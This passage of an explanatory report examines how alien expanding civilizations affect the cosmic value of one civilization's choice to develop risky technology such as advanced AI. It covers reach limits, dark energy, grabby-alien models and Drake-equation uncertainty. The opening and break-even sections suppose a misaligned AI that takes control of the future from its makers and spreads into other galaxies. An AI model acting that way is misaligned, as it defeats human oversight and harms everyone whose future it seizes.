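# Alien civilizations and the counterfactual cosmic value of one civilization's choices

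## What a civilization gives up by staying home

The counterfactual cosmic value of a civilization's choice is the difference the choice makes to how much good the universe ever contains. It equals the value of the whole future if the civilization acts minus the value of the whole future if it does not. A good life adds the same amount wherever it takes place and whoever brought it about.

The choice that could make the largest difference of this kind is whether a civilization develops a technology that may open other galaxies to settlement but may also end in catastrophe. Advanced AI might be such a technology. It could supply the engineering for intergalactic travel, but it could also be misaligned, taking control of the future and pursuing goals its makers did not intend. In this report, "staying home" means giving up the technology for good and, with it, all settlement beyond the civilization's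 own solar system.

Subtracting what others would have done anyway matters because a civilization can create something good without making much difference. A doctor who takes a post nobody else applied for adds all the good she does there. If an equally able doctor would have taken it, she adds almost nothing, though she treats just as many patients. The usual estimates of the value lost by staying home are based on the assumption that no other civilization would settle the galaxies. On that assumption, the loss is enormous.

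### How far settlers could get

Distant galaxies are receding from ours, and the recession is speeding up, so a traveler has to cross space that stretches during the journey. Cosmologists describe the stretching with a scale factor a(t), the size of space at time t relative to its size today. A light year crossed when space has doubled counts for only half a light year on a map of today's galaxies. A probe that keeps up a constant speed v therefore covers, on today's map, a total distance of

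R = ∫ v / a(t) dt, taken from now to the infinite future.

In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, a constant density of dark energy makes the expansion of the universe accelerate, and cosmic distances eventually double every 12 billion years. A probe then covers half as much map distance in each doubling period as in the one before, so the total it can cover is finite however long it travels. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that this total is 16.5 billion light years for a probe moving at the speed of light. Olson (2022) gets 16.6 billion in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, using slightly different measured inputs.

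The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a probe leaving Earth now could ever reach. For a probe travelling at the speed of light, Ord counts about 20 billion of them, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These are less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can in principle see today. The reachable radius is proportional to the probe's speed, so the volume is proportional to the cube of the speed. At 80% of light speed, settlers reach about half the volume, and at 10% they reach only a thousandth. The figures for slower probes assume that they stop along the way to accelerate again, because a coasting probe loses speed as space expands.

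Settlers travelling at light speed would have time to reach nearly all of the reachable galaxies while stars are still burning. They would get to half within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. The expansion of the universe would cut off the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with our own, only after about 150 billion years. It is far less clear how much of the matter settlers could use on arrival. Ord notes that dark matter and thin intergalactic plasma make up 98% of it, and nobody knows how to exploit either.

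Impartiality matters at these distances because a civilization could never hear from many of the colonies it founds. Olson calculates that a new colony can get a signal back to the home galaxy only if it is within vR/(1 + v) of home, where v is the settlers' speed as a fraction of light speed and R is 16.6 billion light years. For settlers traveling at nearly the speed of light, this is half the radius they reach, and so an eighth of the volume. No signal from colonies in the other seven eighths would ever reach home. A civilization that cared only about what it could observe or use at home would give those galaxies no value, whereas an impartial count includes them in full. Olson compares them to remote descendants, whom people care about without ever expecting to meet them.

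### Whether weakening dark energy would change the limit

All of this depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that without this acceleration there is no event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing we do now can ever have an effect. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which ΛCDM sets at exactly −1. According to Ord, the acceleration continues and only finitely many galaxies are ever within reach if w is anywhere between −1 and −1/3, but that limit disappears if w is above −1/3.

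The −1 has been in serious doubt since 2025. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, has traced the history of cosmic expansion using nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, its measurements depart from ΛCDM by about three standard deviations, according to *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025). A Czech report, *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* (Centrum.cz), gives 2.3 for DESI alone and 2.8 to 4.2 with supernovae added, depending on the catalog. Physicists usually require five to claim a discovery. A 2026 result moved part of the evidence back toward a constant, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026), but Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist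 Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. DESI's full five-year analysis should come out in 2027.

Even a confirmed departure would leave the future open, since telescopes only record the past. Tasinato (2026), in *Relaxation Dark Energy*, fits the data with a model in which w drifts up toward 0. Acceleration would then end, and so would the limit on travel, though Tasinato presents this as a conditional extrapolation. Other models that fit the same kind of data point toward collapse. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, examine a model in which the data give a 93.8% preference to a future transition that may end in collapse. In the best fit in *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), the universe ends in about 20 billion years. The same hints could therefore mean that a civilization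 can reach far more of the universe or that it has far less time to use what it reaches. For now, 16.5 billion light years remains the sensible working figure for the limit on travel.

Even if a civilization could travel any distance, it would not gain unlimited territory. Ord points out that it would eventually run into others, as long as the chance of a civilization arising on a given planet is above zero.

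### Waiting and never going

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost while cosmic resources go unused. It considers only the Virgo Supercluster, our own neighborhood, with about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom estimated that, with hardware designs engineers had already outlined, the resources around one star could support 10⁴² computer operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each simulated life lasts a century, each century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. A second estimate, for readers who doubt that computers could host people, assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and still gives a loss of more than 10¹³ lives per second.

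These rates measure how fast uncollected resources run down, and Ord's figures suggest that the proportional loss may be slight. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole through the hot disk around it gives off 5.7% of its mass as energy. If settlers could extract energy from mass in a similar way, the starlight lost before they arrived would hardly matter. Delay would certainly reduce the number of galaxies they could reach, since about three become unreachable every year as the reachable volume shrinks by one part in five billion.

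Bostrom's conclusion also depends on proportions, and it still holds under the smaller estimate of the loss. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses less than 1% of the total. Reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. With Ord's shrinking volume, the same reduction is worth a delay of about 50 million years. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic should be extremely patient about a dangerous technology, provided waiting makes it safer.

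Never expanding is different from expanding late. According to the wiki entry *astronomical waste*, writers who use Bostrom's phrase now usually mean the cost of failed or flawed expansion, while his paper was about the cost of late expansion. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and a permanent decision to stay home fits the second part of that definition. His maxim, to minimize existential risk, supports long delays but makes a permanent delay one of the disasters to avoid.

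### The break-even probability in an empty universe

If a civilization must choose between going ahead and never going, how much danger should it accept? On the scale used here, a good civilization from Earth that settles everything it can reach creates a value of 1. A civilization that stays home creates a value of h, its home value, and a catastrophe leaves a value of m. If the catastrophe is a misaligned AI that takes the same galaxies, m is the value the AI creates with them. This is 0 if the AI makes nothing worth having and negative if it fills them with suffering.

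Let p be the probability of catastrophe. Developing the technology has an expected value of (1 − p) × 1 + p × m, which simplifies to 1 − p(1 − m). Staying home is worth h. The two are equal at the break-even probability

p* = (1 − h) / (1 − m).

With h at one millionth and m at 0, p* is 0.999999. The civilization should go ahead even if its survival depended on tossing nineteen heads in a row. If it depended on tossing twenty, staying home would be better.

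One millionth is a generous estimate of h, the relative value of staying home. The Sun is one star among at least 10²¹, so in strict proportion to resources h would be smaller by a factor of 10¹⁵ or more. The result does not depend much on the cosmology. If slow probes or a collapsing universe made expansion a thousand times less valuable, h would rise to one thousandth and p* would fall only to 0.999. Changes in m matter far more. If a misaligned AI did as much harm as a good civilization would do good, m would be −1 and p* would fall to about one half. If m exceeds h, p* is above 1, and no probability of catastrophe is high enough to favor staying home, because even the catastrophe is worth more.

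The tiny h comes from assuming that value grows in proportion to resources, so that twice as many galaxies yield twice as much good. According to Bostrom, this requires that one person's welfare not count for less because many others are also well off, and that a good not count for less because it comes later. He adds that these conditions can be relaxed as long as a significant part of what matters still adds up in this way, and that what adds up could be friendship or beauty instead of pleasure.

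Many people would still reject the assumption. For someone who thinks a flourishing solar system already holds half of all the value worth having, h is 0.5, and p* is also 0.5 when m is 0. The proportion also fails to hold if only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. As Bostrom describes this view, sudden extinction in 2003 would have been terrible mainly because it would have taken some 40 years from each of about six billion lives. Distant galaxies then matter only if people alive today might live to benefit from them.

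The formula also assumes that the risk is a single event, that success is permanent, and that home is safe. If the technology leads to others just as dangerous, p has to cover the whole series. If life at home is also dangerous, h has to be lower. If the civilization can wait, the alternative to going ahead now is going ahead later with better odds, which is worth vastly more than h. Success is worth so much more than staying home that nearly any gamble is justified when the choice is now or never, but millions of years of caution are justified if waiting improves the odds.

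The formula describes a universe with only one civilization. Ord's limits also apply to an otherwise lifeless universe, and Olson leaves aliens out for simplicity, though he allows that collisions between expanding civilizations may be quite likely. Bostrom noted in a 2003 footnote that the larger the region one considers, the less certain one can be that others will not have settled much of it before anyone from Earth arrives. Valuing staying home at only h assumes that the galaxies Earth leaves alone stay empty forever. If others would settle them, some of the prize may exist anyway. Valuing a catastrophe on Earth at exactly m assumes that it takes nothing from anyone else, but a misaligned AI that spreads from Earth could take galaxies that others would have used well.

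## How expanding civilizations would divide up space

Whether the galaxies Earth leaves alone would stay empty depends on where and when other civilizations start and how fast they travel. Nobody has observed such a civilization, so every estimate comes from a model. In the main models, expanding civilizations start at random places and times, and all spread outward as spheres at the same speed. They stop where they meet, and no new expanding civilization starts inside territory that another already holds. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the traces astronomers might look for, describes expanding civilizations similarly, as rare random points in space and time with a wavefront moving outward from each.

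The rules are crude, but there are reasons for them. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, argues that most expanding civilizations will reach similar technological limits and so travel at similar speeds. They would stop at galaxies along the way to keep their speed from falling as space expands, but each stop would last perhaps one to ten thousand years, compared with millions of years of coasting in between. The rule that civilizations stop expanding where they meet is less certain. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, allow that neighbors might fight over territory instead.

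None of this requires most civilizations to expand. If only one in a thousand does, the rules describe how those few divide up space.

### How much space is still unsettled

Olson's formula gives the fraction of the universe that no expanding civilization has reached by time t:

g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′,t) dt′), with t′ running from the Big Bang to t.

Here f(t′) is the birth rate, the number of expanding civilizations that start per unit of volume per unit of time at the earlier time t′. V(t′,t) is the volume that a civilization starting at t′ would fill by time t if nothing blocked it. This volume is a sphere whose radius is the distance a probe covers between t′ and t, measured on today's map of galaxies. The formula comes from physics, where Guth, Tye and Weinberg used it for bubbles that form at random and grow until they fill space.

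Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, derives a version of it by looking backward from a single galaxy. A civilization that started at time t′ has reached this galaxy by now, time t, if it started inside a sphere of volume V(t′,t) around the galaxy. Multiplying that volume by the birth rate gives the expected number of such starts at t′. Integrating this over all earlier times gives X, the expected number of civilizations that would have arrived by now. If starts are independent, the chance that there were none is exp(−X), so about 37% of galaxies are still unsettled when X is 1, and about one in a thousand when X is 7.

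The integral also includes civilizations that could never have existed because their starting points were already inside another civilization's territory. Including them doesn't affect the result, because a civilization that started inside another's sphere and expanded at the same speed could never overtake the other's frontier, so any galaxy it might have reached would already be taken.

The universe goes from nearly empty to nearly full quite abruptly. In a universe that did not expand, with a constant birth rate, X would grow as the fourth power of time, because the volume of each sphere grows as the cube and new spheres keep appearing. The settled fraction could rise from 10% to 80% as the time available doubled. Cosmic expansion slows this down, but even a low density of civilizations can fill much of the universe. Kipping calculates that if probes travel at a tenth of light speed and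 civilizations could start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full today if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced a civilization. For probes close to light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

### Fitting the model to what we observe

The formula requires the birth rate. Olson estimates how it changes over time by counting Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old. Hanson and colleagues, who call expanding civilizations "grabby," use a simpler curve. In any small region nobody has claimed, the chance that an expanding civilization has started by time t after the Big Bang is (t/k)ⁿ. The constant k sets how common these civilizations are, and the power n sets how steeply their number rises. The model's third parameter is the expansion speed s, and they estimate each of the three from something we can observe.

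The power n is the number of hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions so unlikely that the expected wait for each far exceeds a planet's habitable life. If a transition happens on average once in 100 billion years, it has about a 5% chance of happening on a planet that is habitable for 5 billion years, and nearly twice that chance on a planet that is habitable for twice as long. The chance of completing n such steps in sequence within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Brandon Carter introduced this model for the evolution of intelligence in 1983. Cancer researchers had been using the same mathematics since the 1950s, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations before it turns cancerous.

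The timing of evolution on Earth gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps, n. On the rare planets where every hard step happens within the available window, T, the average time for each step is T/(n + 1), no matter how unlikely the step was. The average time left over at the end is the same. Earth's window for complex life is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, which suggests about four steps. Life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value for n and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible. Kipping notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the idea that evolution works through hard steps at all.

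Hanson and colleagues estimate the constant k from today's date. They assume that humanity has some chance of starting an expanding civilization within about ten million years, and that our date is typical of the dates at which such civilizations start. Today can then be treated as a random draw from those dates, which determines the birth rate to within roughly a factor of two. The inference works even if humanity never expands. They compare it to judging, from how things fall on a strange planet, that you could jump 1.3 meters high, which tells you about the planet's gravity whether or not you jump. The method assumes that expanding civilizations exist, so it can be used to estimate how common they are but provides no evidence that they exist.

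Hanson and colleagues estimate the expansion speed s from the fact that we see no alien civilizations in the sky. They assume that expanding civilizations visibly change the galaxies they take, and in their simulations the visible territories are typically much larger in the sky than the full moon. We see no such territories, which is unsurprising if expansion is fast, because settlers then arrive soon after their light does. Ignoring cosmic expansion, the light from a civilization that starts a billion light years away arrives after a billion years. Settlers at half light speed arrive a billion years after the light, but settlers at 90% of light speed arrive only about 110 million years after it. At such high speeds, most observers on unsettled planets would see nothing yet. Speeds below a third of light speed fit the empty sky badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanding civilizations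 travel at more than half of light speed. If the changes are too subtle for our telescopes, the empty sky doesn't constrain the speed, and astronomers might instead find faint circular borders between settled and unsettled regions.

### What the fitted model predicts

With these fits, expanding civilizations already hold 40 to 50% of the universe. Settlers from Earth would meet another civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The ones that start earliest tend to get the most. Expansion speed doesn't affect how long it takes to meet a neighbor, because halving the speed also halves the distances between starting points. But halving the speed cuts each civilization's territory to an eighth.

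These territories are enormous but small compared with the reachable universe. The count assumes about 70 million galaxies, many of them small, per cubic gigaparsec (a cube 3.26 billion light years on a side). At that density, a probe traveling at light speed could reach nearly 40 billion galaxies from Earth, and a probe at half light speed nearly 5 billion. Even a territory of 30 million galaxies would be less than 1% of what settlers could reach at half light speed if nobody else were there. So if the model is right, Earth's share (the part of the reachable universe that settlers from Earth would reach first) is far smaller than estimates for an empty universe assume.

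Kipping gets a similar settled fraction without using hard steps. He applies the self-indication assumption, under which you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, so universes with more observers like you get more weight. Observers like us are probably rare if expanding civilizations almost never start, because the calculation assumes that the two become more common together. But if expanding civilizations start very often, they leave hardly any planets free for observers like us. Kipping's calculation, which he calls heuristic, puts the greatest weight in between, where 63% of the universe is settled.

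The model also bears on how likely a civilization like ours is to expand. With n at 6, non-expanding civilizations would have to outnumber expanding ones by more than ten thousand to one for us to expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. Evidence of a dead civilization nearby would therefore be bad news for anyone hoping to settle other galaxies, because it would suggest that nearly all civilizations fail to do so or decide not to.

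### Why humanity looks early

Hanson and colleagues think their model is probably right about expanding civilizations because it explains why we exist so early in the history of the universe, which would otherwise be odd.

About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will burn roughly two thousand times as long. If planets around these stars stay habitable, hard steps make intelligent life far more likely to evolve there. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce it. In that case, most intelligent life should arise far in the future, after life on those planets has had time to complete the steps. But humans evolved only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, around a fairly short-lived star.

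Hanson and colleagues calculate how early we are by combining the hard-steps rule with estimates of when stars form and how long they last. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are in the earliest 1% of intelligent life for any n of 2 or more. If no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years and n is 6, we are still in about the earliest 11%. Our date looks ordinary only if the maximum habitable lifetime is short and n is low.

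Expanding civilizations would limit how late civilizations like ours can arise. Civilizations like ours can only arise in galaxies that nobody has taken, so in Olson's terms they arise at a rate proportional to f(t) × g(t), the birth rate times the unsettled fraction. If no civilization expanded, g would stay at 1 and most civilizations would arise late. Expansion would reduce g toward zero within billions of years, so that late majority would never exist. Everyone who evolved in an unclaimed galaxy would have to do so early, and our own early arrival would not be unusual.

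How surprisingly early humanity appeared depends on the assumed birth rate of civilizations. Olson assumes that intelligence appears within 6 billion years of a planet's formation or not at all. Under that assumption, humanity arrives only slightly before the average date, even if there are no expanding civilizations. Humanity looks much earlier if long-lived planets are assumed to remain suitable for intelligence to evolve for as long as their stars burn.

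Long-lived stars may not be good homes for life. Most are red dwarfs, which are small and dim. Their planets tend to keep one face permanently toward the star and are exposed to violent flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that this rules out red dwarfs only if intelligent life has to evolve much as it did on Earth. Ocean worlds, for example, would avoid most of these problems. But Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, find that our orbiting a Sun-like star is evidence against red dwarfs hosting the large majority of all life. Red dwarfs could still host about as much life as Sun-like stars do, and most of that life could lie in the future. So part of our apparent earliness may just reflect that red dwarfs are poor homes for life.

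### Whether the deadline explains our date

The argument from earliness relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some reference class. Its conclusion depends on who belongs to that class. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson 2018) compares humanity with civilizations at our stage that appear in galaxies nobody has taken over. Hanson and colleagues likewise compare our date only with the starting dates of civilizations in unclaimed space.

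Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, objects that this leaves out almost all observers. If expanding civilizations fill the universe, nearly all observers who ever live will belong to them, so a randomly chosen observer should expect to belong to one. We do not, so our early date is as surprising as before. The obvious reply is to count only observers on the planets where their species evolved. Barta answers that if we may exclude settlers because we know we are not settlers, we may also exclude observers around red dwarfs because we know we do not live there, and our date would then need no explanation.

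I think a defender of the argument does have a reason to treat the two cases differently.

A civilization that arose around a red dwarf would be another example of a civilization starting, but a settler from an existing civilization would not. It is therefore reasonable to compare one civilization's starting date with another's, but this does not settle whether expanding civilizations exist.

Brewer and colleagues offer a way to handle this, although they do not discuss Hanson's model. They argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. Enlarging the class multiplies the probability of our evidence by the fraction of the larger class that the smaller one makes up. Settlers belong in the class here because the question is whether they will fill the universe. Suppose we would be in the earliest 1% if there were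 no expanding civilizations. A deadline that makes our date ordinary then makes our evidence up to about a hundred times more probable. But if settlers outnumber observers on their home planets by a million to one, the fact that we are not settlers makes our evidence about a million times less probable. The first factor would be larger under more extreme assumptions about long-lived stars, and the second would be larger if there were more settlers.

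The loss disappears if the settlers are not observers. Barta considers this possibility, along with very small populations and civilizations that destroy everyone, and finds none of them appealing. If unconscious machines filled the galaxies, the argument from earliness would still hold, but those galaxies might contain little of value.

Others reject this kind of reasoning altogether. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), Radford Neal criticizes the Doomsday Argument, according to which our place in the order of human births implies that humanity will probably not last very long. The result depends on whether descendants with computers in their brains would still count as human, and Neal finds it ridiculous that this judgment should affect whether we expect them to colonize the galaxy. The same objection applies to reasoning that depends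 on whether settlers count as observers like us.

Our early date is therefore weak evidence that expanding civilizations exist, and a later analysis by Tristan Cook did not reproduce Hanson's conclusion. The criticism also applies to the estimate that 40 to 50% of the universe is already taken, which treats our date as typical of the same restricted class. Olson's formula is unaffected because it holds for any birth rate.

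### How much neighbors would recover

The displaced fraction, d, is the fraction of Earth's share that other civilizations would eventually settle if no one from Earth did. A simple example, invented for this report, shows what d depends on.

In a simple model, space is a line with Earth in the middle and one neighbor on each side at a distance L. All three civilizations start at the same time and travel at the same speed, and cosmic expansion prevents any of them from traveling farther than H. Suppose L is 10 billion light years and H is 8 billion. If Earth expands, it meets each neighbor halfway and gets 5 billion light years on each side. If Earth doesn't expand, each neighbor travels the full 8 billion light years and stops 2 billion short of Earth. The neighbors then take 3 of the 5 billion light years Earth would have had on each side, so d is 0.6.

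In general, when H is between L/2 and L,

d = 2H/L − 1.

If H is at least L, the neighbors can reach Earth and d is 1. If H is L/2 or less, they cannot reach anything that settlers from Earth would have taken, and d is 0.

Real space has three dimensions, which affects d in two opposite ways. The galaxies that neighbors fail to reach tend to be those closest to Earth, and there are relatively few of these because volume grows as the cube of distance, so d rises. But a handful of neighbors cannot approach from every direction, and the gaps they leave lower d. Lukas Finnveden has used a simulation to estimate how much space other civilizations would take. Civilizations also start at different times, so if no settlers leave Earth, some of the galaxies might go to a later civilization that those settlers would have prevented from arising.

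On Hanson's estimates, d would be close to 1. Settlers who travel at half light speed and meet a neighbor within about two billion years must have started within a few billion light years of that neighbor, whereas cosmic expansion would let them travel about 8 billion light years. If expanding civilizations are much rarer, L could exceed 2H, in which case any space Earth left unsettled would stay empty.

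The range between these outcomes is narrow. In the example, d falls from 1 to 0 as L doubles from H to 2H. In three dimensions, civilizations that are typically twice as far apart are only eight times rarer. Olson thinks we can guess the expansion speed to within a factor of ten, but that the birth rate is vastly more uncertain. Someone whose estimates of the birth rate range over many powers of ten should therefore expect d to be close to 0 or 1, and give much less weight to values in between.

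## The view that no one else would come

If no other expanding civilization ever starts near enough to reach Earth's share, the displaced fraction d is 0, and staying home loses as much value as it would in an otherwise lifeless universe.

The best argument that we are alone starts by showing that we never had good grounds to expect anyone else. Many people find it hard to believe that we are alone, because settlers traveling at light speed could reach at least 10²¹ stars, and they feel sure that somebody else has arisen around one of them. The conflict between that expectation and a sky that looks lifeless is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was.

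### Why a high average allows an empty universe

The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we could detect today:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of them with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. Life appears on a fraction f_l of the habitable planets and becomes intelligent on a fraction f_i of the planets with life. A fraction f_c of intelligent species become detectable and remain detectable for L years. Astronomers know the first factors fairly well, but nobody knows f_l even roughly.

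People usually enter a best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses an invented example to show how badly this can mislead. Suppose the chance that a civilization arises around a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Entering the average, 0.1, for all nine gives one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if you repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

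The average is 100 in both calculations. In the second, a few draws produce thousands of civilizations and pull the average up, while the median draw gives only about nine. Similarly, if a coin toss decided whether a galaxy had 200 civilizations or none, the average would also be 100, but half of all galaxies would be empty.

Sandberg and colleagues then do the same with real estimates. Published values of N run from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁸, and 64% of them are above 100. When they draw each factor at random from the published values and multiply the factors together, the mean is 53 million civilizations in the galaxy. Yet 30% of the results are below one, and 10% are below 10⁻¹⁰. At that level, we should expect to be alone in the observable universe.

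Their second calculation uses their own judgment of what science knows about each factor. The rate at which life begins depends on how much suitable chemistry a young planet has, which could vary by 20 orders of magnitude, and on how rare the right molecular accident is. If a long molecule has to form in one particular arrangement by chance, the rate drops exponentially with the molecule's length. They center the rate on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, and give it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean of N is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The chance that we are alone is 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, those chances are 41% and 32%.

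The 38% depends heavily on where they center that curve. The curve is so wide that nearly half of the probability falls below any threshold near the center. No evidence rules out a center 50 orders of magnitude lower, which would raise the figure to about three quarters. So 38% is reasonable as a summary of how little we know, but it is far from a measurement.

The width does make it easy to convert the figure into a statement about d, even though N needs correcting. N counts civilizations that are detectable at one time, whereas any that ever start could take galaxies, but only some of them expand. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) calculates the birth rate of expanding civilizations by multiplying the birth rate of civilizations at our stage by the chance that one expands. Neighbors also have to start within about twice the distance a probe can travel. That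 region holds a little over a third of the observable universe for probes at light speed, and about a twentieth for probes at half light speed. But on Sandberg's curve, each factor of ten moves the 38% by less than one percentage point, so corrections of a factor of ten thousand either way would leave the chance that d is 0 between 35% and 41%.

Even that chance would account for most of what Earth could expect to lose by staying home. Earth's share would be the entire reachable universe if nobody else came, but less than 1% of that on Hanson's estimates for settlers travelling at half light speed.

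Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel have shown that correlations between the factors can affect arguments of this kind. Sandberg and colleagues tested two sources of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts sterilizing whole regions, and found modest effects.

### What the silence adds

None of this takes into account that we have seen no sign of other civilizations. Finding nobody around 1,000 sampled stars raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38% to 39%, and finding nobody within about 59 light years raises it to 42%. The absence of settlers in our part of the galaxy raises it to 85%, because settling the Milky Way would take around ten million years by most estimates, and the galaxy is billions of years old.

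That 85% assumes that civilizations settle other stars when they can. This is the right assumption for d, since only settlers can take galaxies. The 85% is less convincing for fast settlers from other galaxies, because if they had reached a planet, probably nobody like us would be there to notice.

The silence is also evidence about whether Earth could expand. If the sky were quiet because every civilization fails before it reaches other galaxies, Earth would probably fail too, and it would lose little by not trying. But when Sandberg and colleagues update on the silence, the median of f_l, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median of L, how long a civilization stays detectable, falls at most by half. The estimate of f_l falls more because it is the most uncertain factor, so the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare.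 This would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about life's origin and evolution to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance that an intelligent species becomes detectable were just as uncertain.

### Was our evolution lucky or slow?

Biology offers some evidence about how rare life like ours is. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) use the hard-steps argument to estimate how hard the steps were. They assume that each transition had a constant chance of happening per year once the previous one was complete. They ask which rates fit the dates on Earth: oceans about 4.2 to 4.4 billion years ago, life by 3.8 billion, complex cells by 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction by 1.2 billion, and intelligence now, with about a billion habitable years left.

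The dates rule out very fast rates but set no limit on how slow the rates could be, because on the rare planets where hard steps finish in time, the steps' average dates don't depend on how hard they were. We could only have evolved on such a planet, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divide the likelihood of the dates by the chance that all the transitions finish in time.

The calculation starts by giving equal weight to every power of ten for each transition's waiting time, from a bacterium's doubling time up to 10¹⁹ years. With three transitions (life, complex cells and intelligence), this gives a 16% chance that a habitable planet's odds of completing them are worse than one in 10²⁴, or roughly one success per observable universe. Taking account of when the transitions happened on Earth raises that chance to 70%. With sexual reproduction as a fourth transition, the chance rises from 29%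 before considering the dates to 89% after.

These percentages depend on the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years, because the dates fit long and extremely long waits equally well. But only a very low limit would reverse the conclusion. With three transitions, the limit on every average wait would have to fall to 40 billion years before there was even a one-in-ten probability that planets have better than 10% odds. Discovering a second, independent origin of life on Earth would do more to weaken the conclusion, because it would rule out extremely slow rates for that step.

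Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. The usual candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans, each of which seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give several reasons why a step might look unique without being unlikely. Other lineages may have taken it and died out without leaving recognizable fossils. For example, the ancestors of plants and algae captured photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago, and this looked like a unique event until biologists found that an amoeba had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of the amoeba's group are known, and if they had lived and died out in the distant past, we would almost certainly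 not know about them. Alternatively, the first lineage to take a step may have filled the niche and kept others out, or changed the planet so much that the step could not happen again.

Humans would then have appeared late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen reached such levels reliably only around 400 million years ago, so Earth could not have supported us for the first 91% of its history, no matter how easily we could have evolved.

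Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted hard steps, and the oxygen explanation leaves a coincidence unexplained. Oxygen took billions of years to build up, and the Sun will also take billions of years to make Earth uninhabitable, with no obvious reason for the two times to be similar. The similarity may just be chance on one planet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the later transitions could begin only once oxygen was high enough, and more than 60% of the probability still fell on odds worse than one in 10¹².

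Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two explanations. He adds periods during which the next step cannot happen because the planet is still changing. If those delays total Δ, the last of n hard steps in a habitable lifetime t_h comes on average at

(n × t_h + Δ) / (n + 1).

Humans appeared four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period of 5.7 billion years, which best fits four unlikely evolutionary steps if there were no delays, or two or three if there were delays of 1.5 billion years. A single step with odds of one in 10³⁰ would be enough to leave us alone in the universe, so fewer steps doesn't necessarily mean more civilizations.

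Telescopes could test this disagreement. Watson expects oxygen-producing photosynthesis to be a hard step. If he is right, we should find almost no planets whose air contains both oxygen and traces of gases such as methane, a combination that is a strong sign of photosynthesis. If there are no hard steps, most planets with life that stay habitable long enough should develop oxygen-rich air. Finding many such planets would make it considerably less likely that d is 0, though the later steps could still be rare.

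### A lower limit from our own existence

Baak and Snoek (2026) object in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* that Sandberg and colleagues ignore our own civilization, which certainly exists. Let n be the expected number of active technological civilizations in the observable universe, including ours. The chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, which is below 5% when n is below 0.051. They reject those values, at 95% confidence, as incompatible with our existence.

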